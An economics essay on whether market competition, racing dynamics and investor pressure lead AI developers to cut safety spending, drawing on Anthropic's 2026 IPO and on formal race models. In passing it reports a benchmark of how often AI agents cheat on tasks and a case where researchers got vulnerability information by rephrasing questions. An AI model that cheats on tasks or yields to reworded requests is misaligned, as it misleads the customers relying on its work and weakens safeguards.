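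Businesses are more likely than consumers to notice when an AI product harms them. A company can see what it lost when its agent makes an expensive mistake. A consumer who enjoys a model's flattery may never connect it with the harm it does, and a developer that measures success by daily visits will see only the enjoyment. In such cases, competition can work against private safety too. In Tsoy's terms, harm affects what customers buy only if it shows up in their costs.

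### Can safety attract customers?

Anthropic is the developer most closely associated with safety, and it has grown fastest among business customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. Safety spending hasn't stopped this growth, but safety may not have caused it, because Anthropic also had the most popular coding tools.

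Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes closer to a test of how customers respond, because the company took a public stand at a known date. In early 2026 it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government blacklisted it in response. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, a little over 1% of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter.

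Some consumers evidently approved. At the end of February, CNBC reported that Claude had reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. The dispute probably caused this, because the ranking changed within days of it. In April, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the spending-management company Ramp, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). This change is harder to interpret, because Anthropic had been gaining on OpenAI for two years.

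Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* reports that revenue growth sped up from 132% in the first quarter to 144% in the second. Most of the increase is much more likely to have come from better models and more computing capacity than from the refusal. The customers quoted in the Axios story were worried about the cost of AI, and one said that some open-source models were as good "without the price tag". If the refusal caused the whole increase, it was worth about $570 million in second-quarter sales, nearly three times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract.

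This refusal also differs from most safety measures because it attracted enormous publicity and took nothing away from ordinary customers, hardly any of whom wanted to build autonomous weapons. A stricter biology filter attracts no such attention and sometimes blocks legitimate work. Anthropic may have found that customers like a developer with principles, but that doesn't mean they'll accept a worse product for the sake of those principles.

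### Penalties from the government

The Pentagon, also a customer, had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by June, according to Roytburg's *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026). Any dissatisfied customer can switch suppliers, but the government also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which discouraged other organisations from buying Claude. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that a ruling on 27 August found the label to be unlawful retaliation.

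Competition played little part in that penalty. No rival won the work by offering a cheaper or better model, and a developer with no rivals could have been treated the same way. The penalty is still a cost of caution that a developer has to count when deciding whether to refuse a government's terms, but the selection argument wouldn't help predict it.

In June the government penalised Anthropic again, this time because it considered a model too dangerous. Roytburg cites media reports that Amazon researchers got information about software vulnerabilities from Fable 5 by rephrasing their questions, and reported this to the White House. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to the statement quoted in JetStream's *AI Advisory* (2026).

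Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. Amazon's role complicates matters because it both invests heavily in Anthropic and sells competing models.

Whether or not the order was justified, a developer can evidently lose its best product overnight because officials think its safeguards are too weak. The 19 days would have cost Anthropic about $480 million if Fable had otherwise brought in a fifth of the company's average daily revenue that quarter (an invented share) and none of that spending had moved to older Claude models. A developer that expects more orders like this has a commercial reason to spend on external safety, even if no customer asks for it. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst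 quoted by Roytburg, thought OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model.

### Do sales follow measured behaviour?

If customers reward private safety, developers whose agents behave well should gain sales, other things being equal. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes these results from 25 test scenarios:

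| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Third-quarter revenue is a poor test of whether customers respond to these cheating rates. Anthropic had much higher revenue than OpenAI that quarter, although its model cheated about five times as often. But customers couldn't have seen the rates then, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only in November. OpenAI's lower rate may help its sales in the coming months, so revenue in 2027 would be a better test.

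Comparing companies is also misleading when one company's models differ so much. Google's two models have cheating rates of 8.0% and 62.8%. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, and someone who buys one for simple tasks may not mind checking the results. A fair comparison would follow the same customers over time and see whether they shift their spending when a new release cheats more or less than the last one at a similar price and ability.

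How much customers should care about cheating depends on what it costs them. Suppose an undetected cheat costs $50 to fix, and agents cheat as often in ordinary work as in Gray Swan's scenarios, which they may not. Cheating then adds $0.40 to the cost of each task with Astra, $2.05 with Fable and about $25 with Grok. A customer who finds Fable slightly better at coding could sensibly ignore the $1.65 difference from Astra on a task that saves an engineer two hours. The gap between Fable and Grok is much harder to ignore. Very bad behaviour should therefore reduce sales more reliably than small improvements among the leaders increase them.

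Even if cheating by AI agents were strongly linked to sales, a developer couldn't use that link to judge whether it could afford a stricter biology filter, because an agent's honesty benefits the customer, while the filter mainly protects other people.

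## Racing for the lead among a few firms

A developer with loyal customers and high margins can afford a biology filter that brings in no revenue, but it may still not want one if the industry's biggest reward goes to whoever is ahead.

As an invented example, suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year in profit, and a safety measure would cost it $1 billion and delay its next model by six weeks. If developers competed only on price, it could pay that bill for many years. But suppose the winner of the race will also gain $500 billion, and the delay cuts this developer's chance of winning from 33% to 31%. The delay then costs it another $10 billion on average. A poorer rival whose chance fell by the same amount would also lose $10 billion, so being rich doesn't make the delay any cheaper.

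Price competition limits how much a developer can spend on safety, and a race limits how much it is willing to spend. A company that hosts open models has thin margins and can't afford much safety work, but it has no reason to rush. The leading developers can generally afford more, but they do have a reason to rush.

### Races that firms run once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In it, several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *x* − *s* wins, so each unit of safety lowers a team's performance by one unit. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. If it is unsafe, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

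"Enmity", *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. It is 0 if the team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and 1 if it considers that victory as bad as a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*.

Say the leader is 0.2 more capable than its rival, and both know it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.2, which is then also its chance of a safe win. If the rival lets the leader win, it expects *s* × (1 − *e*). It therefore holds back as long as

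*s* − 0.2 ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ 0.2 / *e*

The highest safety level the leader can maintain is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, regardless of its wealth. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (*e* = 1), that level is only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. It rises to 0.4 when *e* is 0.5, and the leader can be completely safe when *e* is below 0.2.

Extra teams raise the risk of disaster because they shrink the typical gap between the best two. If capabilities lie between 0 and 1 and enmity is total, the average chance of disaster is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If capabilities range up to 4, so that skill matters more than cutting corners, the chance with two teams falls to 23%.

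*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a small lead does not guarantee victory. The winner gets a prize if nobody causes a disaster, every developer suffers a loss if somebody does, and each pays for its own compute.

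The odds that a developer avoids disaster rise with its safety compute and fall with its own performance, because a more capable system is harder to make safe:

odds = *A* × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ), where performance = *B* × (performance compute)^β

Here θ measures how much harder safety gets as performance rises. If α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(0.5 − 0.75), or about 0.84, so a 10% chance of causing a disaster becomes nearly 12%. With θ = 0.5, the same doubling cuts the chance to about 8.5%. Jensen and colleagues show that when the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

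Safety also depends on the size of the lead, according to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain summary of the paper. Safety is highest when one developer has an overwhelming advantage, because it can win easily and spend its remaining resources on safety. It is lower when rivals are evenly matched, and can be worst when one has a small lead, because the others find it worthwhile to give up safety to catch up. A modest subsidy for a careful developer can therefore reduce overall safety by prompting its rivals to cut theirs.

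Part of this depends on the prize having a fixed size. If a developer far ahead could still earn more money by improving its models, it would have a reason to keep spending on performance after its rivals had given up.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.) In the model, when more firms share the same pool of resources, each puts a larger part of its share into speed. The industry then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

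They also find that firms expect to gain from reaching AGI when the market is below a critical size, but that above this size firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose three firms could race for a prize worth 60, each would lose 100 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 40% whether or not one particular firm takes part. That firm expects 0.6 × 60/3 − 0.4 × 100 = −28 if it races and −40 if it stays out. Dziuda gives the same reason in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A firm hit by the disaster anyway "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

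The expected loss of 40 is on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) develops this point and concludes that developers will keep deploying early unless the one that causes the disaster bears enough of the cost itself. A larger shared disaster doesn't change a firm's choice if the firm can't affect its probability. Real developers presumably affect it a little, and each has more effect when there are fewer of them.

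The critical size also determines whether slack, meaning more resources per firm, makes the outcome safer or riskier. Slack always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make the outcome safer, because a firm can spend more on both safety and speed, but in a crowded market it raises the risk. Anthropic's large cash holdings could therefore improve or worsen safety, depending on how many serious rivals it has.

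### Deploying early, or letting a rival go first

Choi and colleagues study two firms that choose when to release a model that might be dangerous. A firm can release it now, learn whether it is safe, and withdraw it if it isn't, or it can first spend a period testing, which may miss the danger. If only one firm releases early and its model proves safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other firm enters.

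Suppose each model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A firm with the whole market earns 1 per period from a safe model and pays 4.5 in liability for a dangerous one. If it releases now, it loses 0.1 on average in the first period (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5). Suppose also that testing would catch every danger, so the firms would do best if both waited.

Now suppose an early firm keeps 70% of the market, and the two models' risks are partly related, so that there is a 72% chance that both are safe. The head start is then worth 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144, which is more than 0.1, so both firms release early. Each expects to earn 0.39, but would expect 0.44 if both waited.

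If the early firm would keep only 60%, the head start is worth 0.072. Each firm then releases early if it expects the other to, and waits if it expects the other to wait. The economists call this a race driven by fear of missing out. If the early firm would keep only 55%, both firms wait. The size of the first-mover advantage can therefore matter more than the danger, at least over this range.

Poor testing can cause the opposite problem, in which both firms hold back their models. Suppose the two models are either both dangerous or both safe, the chance of danger is 26%, and testing catches 70% of dangerous models. If the early firm gets a 60% share, neither wants to release first, because each would rather learn from the other's experience. Their combined profit is 0.14, compared with 0.31 if one had gone ahead.

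This case is perhaps less reassuring than it looks, because a cautious developer gains from waiting only if a rival's failure is serious enough to learn from but mild enough that both firms survive. A faulty coding agent is more likely to meet both conditions than a lost war against a misaligned AI.

### Firms that can respond to each other

In the models above, firms choose their safety effort or release date with little chance to react to each other, though real developers watch each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed of development at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed below that maximum. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a constant risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

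Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Suppose that a firm's progress at full speed raises its own profit by 50% a year and lowers its rival's by 45% a year, and that safety progresses at half of full speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety progress, each firm's annual profit growth falls by half the difference between 50% and 45%, or 2.5 percentage points. If only one firm slows, its growth falls by half of 50%, or 25 percentage points.

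If racing brings a yearly risk of disaster below 2.5%, the firms race. If the risk is above 25%, a firm would want to slow down even if its rival never did, so the race can't last. Between 2.5% and 25%, both racing and pacing (keeping level with the safety threshold) are stable. Each firm would prefer that both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

The middle range is wide here because most of a firm's gain comes at its rival's expense. The less a race benefits the industry as a whole, the easier it is to sustain an agreement to slow down, but the more tempting it is to race if no firm expects the others to keep the agreement.

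In the pacing outcome, a leader that is not too far above the threshold pauses until its rival catches up, and then they continue together. If safety is too far behind, the leader won't wait, because waiting would forgo a lot of growth while existing models remain dangerous.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it releases a model, a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead that its rival can't take back later. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 10% a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that firms can sustain pacing despite a delay of up to 3.8 years in seeing each other's progress if the yearly risk from racing is 10%, but only about three and a half months if the risk is 3%. Secrecy therefore matters most when the risk is modest but not negligible. Outside evaluators who work inside the labs could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh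 give METR as an example.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same pair, covers firms that can't restart once they stop. Fast detection limits the race in this case too. If a firm that stops is noticed within days, its rival gains little by holding out longer, and both lose value as the race goes on.

### Gan's calculation: 18 months or 69

These models show the direction of a race's effect but not its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect using illustrative assumptions, many of which come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

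Three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research, gives a fixed 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Going slower gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. At the assumed racing pace, with 50% of compute going to capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

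A catastrophe from any lab wipes out all of them. If there is none, every lab keeps a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize worth 3*B*. A lab's chance of winning depends on when it finishes:

chance of winning = e^(−κ*T*) / (sum of e^(−κ*T*) over all labs)

where *T* is the lab's finishing time in months and κ (kappa) is 0.075. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, so an early finish helps without settling the matter.

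Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. A month saved is worth 0.25% to a lab because it gets its money sooner, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize improve. But a lab bears only a third of the danger it creates, and its two rivals bear the rest. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The lab therefore accepts the month only if it cuts the total danger by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. (Strictly, this is a reduction of 0.083 in the accumulated hazard, which is slightly different from the probability.)

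If one rule set the same research share for every lab, no lab could improve its odds, and the labs together would count all the danger. They would accept the month for a cut of only 0.25%. At the racing pace, another month of delay is worth 8.3%, so the rule would slow the labs a great deal:

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
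| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The share of the race attributed to the contest for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab bear all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, that average falls to 44%, so the shared danger explains more of the race than the prize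 does.

Gan partly assumes the contest's importance, setting the share of compute that racing labs spend on research at 50% and then picking the κ that makes this their best choice. This shows that impatience and the shared danger alone can't explain a race that fast, but it doesn't show that labs are racing for a prize. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50% the best choice.

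One lab's restraint achieves little in Gan's model. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three labs. By Gan's formulas, the restrained lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%. The economists in the UChicago Harris article are more hopeful that rivals will slow down in response to a credible commitment. The rivals in Gan's model do slow down after a large commitment, but not by much.

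However, that lab gives up nearly all its research, far more than any developer has done. Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research compute to safety in the week it measured. If a lab in Gan's model cut its capability research by 6%, from 50% of compute to 47%, while its rivals changed nothing, it would finish about ten days later and its chance of winning would fall from 33.3% to 32.8%. A 20% cut would delay it by five or six weeks and lower its chance to 31%.

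So in the same model, extreme restraint is hopeless for a developer, but ordinary safety spending barely weakens its position. The developer might still not choose that spending, because even half a percentage point of a very large prize is a lot of money.

Requiring every lab to do more safety work reduces risk, but by less than one might expect. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, racing labs would put the other 75% into capability research and none into serving customers, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan uses this result to argue that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits, would not slow the race.

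Gan also finds a remedy that few labs would like, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings at once. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance everyone's models and increase the danger for everyone. The labs would therefore slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that labs would withhold some findings and that foreign rivals would read the rest.

### How well the assumptions hold

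Most of these results depend on how much of the reward goes to the winner. In Gan's model, a ten-day delay matters fairly little to the labs because κ is low. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is behind by any amount gets nothing, so a ten-day delay could lose it the whole reward. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) vary this directly in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and find that firms generally cut more corners when a small lead is more decisive. Halving κ in Gan's model cuts research from 50% to 8% of compute, and doubling it raises research to the limit.

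The market so far looks much closer to Gan's version than to Armstrong's. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among business customers within two years, and models stay on the price-quality frontier for only a few months. Choi and colleagues list reasons why being first might become more valuable: user data improves models, agents that know a customer's habits are harder to replace, and better models speed up research on the next one. They also cite Hagiu and Wright, who think the data advantage may be weak where rivals can get similar data or where learning soon levels off.

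But a race depends on what developers believe about the prize, and they may expect a decisive one that never comes. People may also react to a race in ways that payoffs don't capture. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development responded to the level of risk, their taste for risk, or the state of the race. As the title indicates, people took the unsafe option when they fell behind. The participants were not running AI companies, but the result fits Jensen and colleagues' prediction about laggards. It suggests that developers trying to catch up, such as Meta and xAI, may be under more pressure than the leaders.

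The models also differ on whether developers should know each other's positions. In Armstrong and colleagues' paper, knowing more makes the race more dangerous. Emery and colleagues find that this holds only when small leads are decisive. Otherwise, firms that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the harm when firms discover they are close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness helps because a firm can respond quickly when its rival cheats. Developers now know a lot about each other's released AI models and much less about internal ones, which is probably a bad combination for any agreement to slow down.

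Racing models also simplify by assuming a trade-off between speed and safety. Jensen and colleagues allow for cases without one, which may include self-driving cars, since a car has to be both safe and capable to sell. When buyers demand safety for themselves, racing models overstate the trade-off.

Gan fixes the share of compute that goes to safety, and Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed of safety research. In their models, a firm can make itself safer only by going slower. A real developer with plenty of money might speed up its safety research without slowing anything else, for instance by hiring people who wouldn't otherwise work on AI. High margins would then improve safety, even in a race. They would help less if chips were what limited safety research, since the firm could use the same chips to train a better model.

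### Do leads compound?

In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", which means getting AI to improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If so, a small lead now might become a large one later.

If two labs follow the same path and each lab's speed depends only on how good its own models are, a lab that is three months behind stays three months behind however fast progress gets. But the difference in ability between them grows as progress speeds up. On Gan's assumed path, the second half of the capability scale takes only the last 3 of the 18 months, so a lab three months behind would be only halfway up the scale when the leader reached the top.

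For the lead to grow in time as well, the leader needs a further advantage, such as revenue that buys chips its rivals can't get. Rivals shorten the lead by copying. Followers have mostly kept up so far. Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight models are about six months behind, and Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But that record comes mostly from years when people did nearly all the research, so it's weaker evidence about a period when AI does most of it.

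Anthropic's claim is still plausible in a limited form. A lab that refused to use AI in its research, and so moved at half its rivals' speed, would fall another six months behind every year and soon leave the frontier. But if a lab starts training six weeks late, as Anthropic now plans to, and then moves at its rivals' speed, it stays six weeks behind. A safety measure that permanently slows research threatens a developer's position far more than a one-time delay that sets it back equally in the first year. The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for research falls between the two because it recurs with every model.

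Even a six-week lead could matter if the leader could use it to shut out its rivals, perhaps by winning over the customers and suppliers they need. No company has done this with an AI lead so far. A company also has reasons to stress the danger of being shut out in its prospectus, since leaving out a risk can lead to lawsuits and including an unlikely one does little harm.

### The case for having few competitors

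Although concentration usually worries economists because it raises prices, in a race it has the advantage that each firm bears more of the danger it creates. With two labs in Gan's model, each bears half the danger and has fewer rivals to take the prize from. A lab then accepts a month of delay if the delay cuts the danger by at least 5.0%, compared with 8.3% for three labs and 10.6% for four. A single lab would need a cut of only 0.25%, the same as under the common rule.

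This advantage has limits. A single lab would still ignore harm to the public beyond its own losses, because Gan's common rule serves only the labs' joint interests. The comparison also assumes that the danger doesn't depend on the number of labs. If every lab instead adds its own danger, each may slow down when another joins, but the total risk still rises with each additional lab in the cases Gan calculates. Jensen and colleagues' result on small leads also means that two unequal remaining labs could be riskier than the comparison suggests.

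Agreement is also easier when there are fewer firms. Three developers form three pairs that need to trust and check each other, while six form fifteen. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists ways they could cooperate: testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses, sharing safety methods, pooling compute for safety work, or agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Some of these lower the cost of safety for everybody and need little trust, but a pause needs a lot because a developer that secretly continues improves its chance of winning.

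A pause also comes closest to what antitrust law exists to prevent, because companies that jointly hold back a product are restricting output. Felstead analyses this concern along with price fixing, market division and the exchange of sensitive information. Until 2024, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines acknowledging that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter labs from working together on safety, and suggests new laws or official guidance to protect them. Anthropic asked regulators for such guidance in 2024.

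Existing antitrust law leaves developers some room to cooperate on safety. Gan points to Justice Department guidance on joint research and standard-setting, which applies a "rule of reason" under which authorities weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, rather than treating it as illegal from the start. An agreement on safety tests would probably fare better than one on release dates, and one that also covered prices would fare worst. The distinction is harder to apply in practice, since developers that meet regularly to discuss safety could also discuss prices.

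Agreements may also break down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long run. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, a voluntary agreement can last without court enforcement as long as breaking it is visible and starts a race that everyone wants to avoid. It is much less likely to last if one party thinks the danger is small, because the threat of a race then does little to deter that party.

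An agreement among American developers would also leave out the Chinese ones, so it could last only about as long as the American lead of six to twelve months. If the three labs in Gan's model could delay for at most 12 months, the best common rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, while a rule without a deadline would cut it to 6%. Even the 12-month rule reduces the chance more than one lab does in the model by giving up almost all of its research alone.

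## Pressure from investors and employees

A developer's executives may be willing to bear a safety cost, but they need investors' money and researchers' labour to stay at the frontier. Investors can demand higher returns or try to replace the executives, and researchers can leave to work elsewhere.

### How investors punish waste

Suppose a company makes a profit of $10 billion a year and investors want a 5% return, so they value it at $200 billion. Its managers then start spending $1 billion a year on something that brings in no revenue. Profit falls to $9 billion, and the company's value falls to $180 billion.

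To raise $20 billion, the company now has to give new investors 10% of its shares, up from about 9%. Shareholders who dislike this can elect directors who will replace the managers. If shareholders don't replace the managers, an outside buyer can offer a little over $180 billion for the whole company, end the spending and own a business worth $200 billion.

A higher cost of capital is a milder penalty for safety spending than it sounds. The people who owned shares when the spending began take the loss, and anyone who buys at the lower price still earns 5%. Investors will therefore finance a company with high safety costs if its shares are cheap enough and the costs are predictable. They may refuse if they can't tell how large the costs will become.

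### The case that investors will get their way

The strong version of the pressure argument is that frontier AI costs too much for anyone but a profit-maximiser to finance. On this view, a founder's mission can last while it costs little, but investors will insist on dropping it once it becomes expensive. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep releasing better models to justify valuations in the trillions. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Cornell professor Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that she expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

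Anthropic's compute contracts are the best evidence for this view. These commitments had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, and payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year. Revenue has to grow by more than 70% from its third-quarter pace to cover the compute alone.

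Fixed payments also make lost sales more expensive. If a safety measure reduced sales by 4%, Anthropic would lose only its profit on those sales if it could return the chips it no longer needed. Since it can't, it could lose nearly all the revenue from them, $2.7 billion a year. For now the loss would probably be smaller, because Anthropic has more demand than it can serve and could sell the spare capacity to someone else. A pause in training would also free up chips.

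Anthropic's borrowing can also become more expensive if its sales disappoint. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) describes up to $42 billion in convertible notes (debt that the lender can exchange for shares) that Anthropic may issue to the chip company Broadcom. The interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which would add $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, receiving about $49 billion in shares for $42 billion of debt. A safety measure that pushed revenue below the conditions would presumably raise the interest rate just as a bad product would.

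UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) says Anthropic's wait before using a new model for research is only 14 days because investors want quick releases. Even without investor pressure, competition with other AI companies gives Anthropic enough reason to keep the wait short, since it binds only Anthropic.

### Cash and votes

Anthropic's listing is some evidence against the strong version of this claim. The company told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI poses "existential risks to humanity" and that shareholders may find it hard to replace its directors and managers (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). Investors still bought more shares than Anthropic had first planned to sell, at a price above the range it had set. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*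 (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest initial public offering on record.

Investors may have paid less because of the unusual terms. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion including staff options, compared with the $2 trillion under discussion in early October. If worries about safety spending and weak voting rights explained that whole gap, they cost Anthropic about $26 billion in proceeds. They surely explain much less, because growth had also slowed. Mowshowitz suggests another reason for investors' calm: Anthropic plays down in the prospectus its willingness to bear real safety costs. On that reading, investors mostly doubted that they would have to pay for expensive caution, rather than accepting it.

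About $79 billion from Anthropic's public offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to business partners should bring its cash to roughly $237 billion before fees. If revenue stopped growing and costs other than compute stayed at about 49% of revenue, as in the first half of 2026, Anthropic could meet its compute payments until early 2030. But Mowshowitz expects the company to need still more compute, and it would find it hard to raise the money after three years of flat revenue.

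The partners who bought shares privately include Broadcom, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft, all of which sell chips or computing power and gain when Anthropic uses more. Some of Anthropic's largest suppliers are also its rivals. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) lists commitments of about $121 billion to Google and up to $120.5 billion to the AI unit of SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. If Anthropic slows down, it still has to pay both of them, and they can spend the money on their own models.

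However, suppliers also suffer if Anthropic fails. Broadcom has guaranteed part of the financing for one $63 billion equipment purchase and could lose up to $43 billion on it. In a crisis, Broadcom might prefer to renegotiate.

Shareholders have little power to replace Anthropic's managers. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds another special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. A hostile buyer therefore couldn't win control even by buying every share on the market.

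Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a Reuters explainer published by CNA, reports that a Delaware judge ruled this year that such companies needn't accept the highest reasonable price when they are for sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors didn't have this freedom, because Elon Musk offered so much that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders.

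These rules protect the founders' choices, whatever they are. The law doesn't require an independent audit of the mission, and only shareholders with 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth, can sue the board for neglecting it. At Anthropic, $2 million is about 16,000 shares, so a group of worried investors could meet that threshold. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Founders who believe that falling behind is dangerous may therefore race even without pressure from shareholders.

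Google and Meta depend even less on investors for new money, because their advertising businesses pay for their models and their founders control the votes. They could afford large safety costs for years, and also a long price war against a more cautious rival. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reports the analyst Gil Luria's view that Google and Microsoft could profit from a general slowdown, since they could stop building data centres and collect the returns on the ones they have. Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected Meta and others to use the time to catch up if only OpenAI and Anthropic slowed.

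Google also has a reason to want Anthropic to do well. Its stake of at least 9% was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Google's parent company gets back about nine cents of every dollar of value that Anthropic takes from Google, so the stake softens the rivalry only slightly.

OpenAI is the most exposed of the three leaders to investor pressure. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, which would cover less than three years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate. Its formal safety rules are stronger than Anthropic's. Reuters reports that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires the board to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, on safety and security matters. But OpenAI needs new money every few years, so its board has to think about investors despite this requirement.

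Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI wouldn't list its shares in 2026 because it had safety and alignment work to do. *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (Financial Express, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's June statement that some of its plans are "likely easier as a private company". Large losses would be another good reason to wait.

### What share prices show

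On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed. The following Monday, an index of chip companies fell by about 6%. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, rose by almost 2%.

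The split fits Luria's argument that a slowdown would hurt the companies that sell computing power more than the ones that buy it. But oil had also passed $108 a barrel that day, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Reports taken at different times differ on whether Meta rose or fell.

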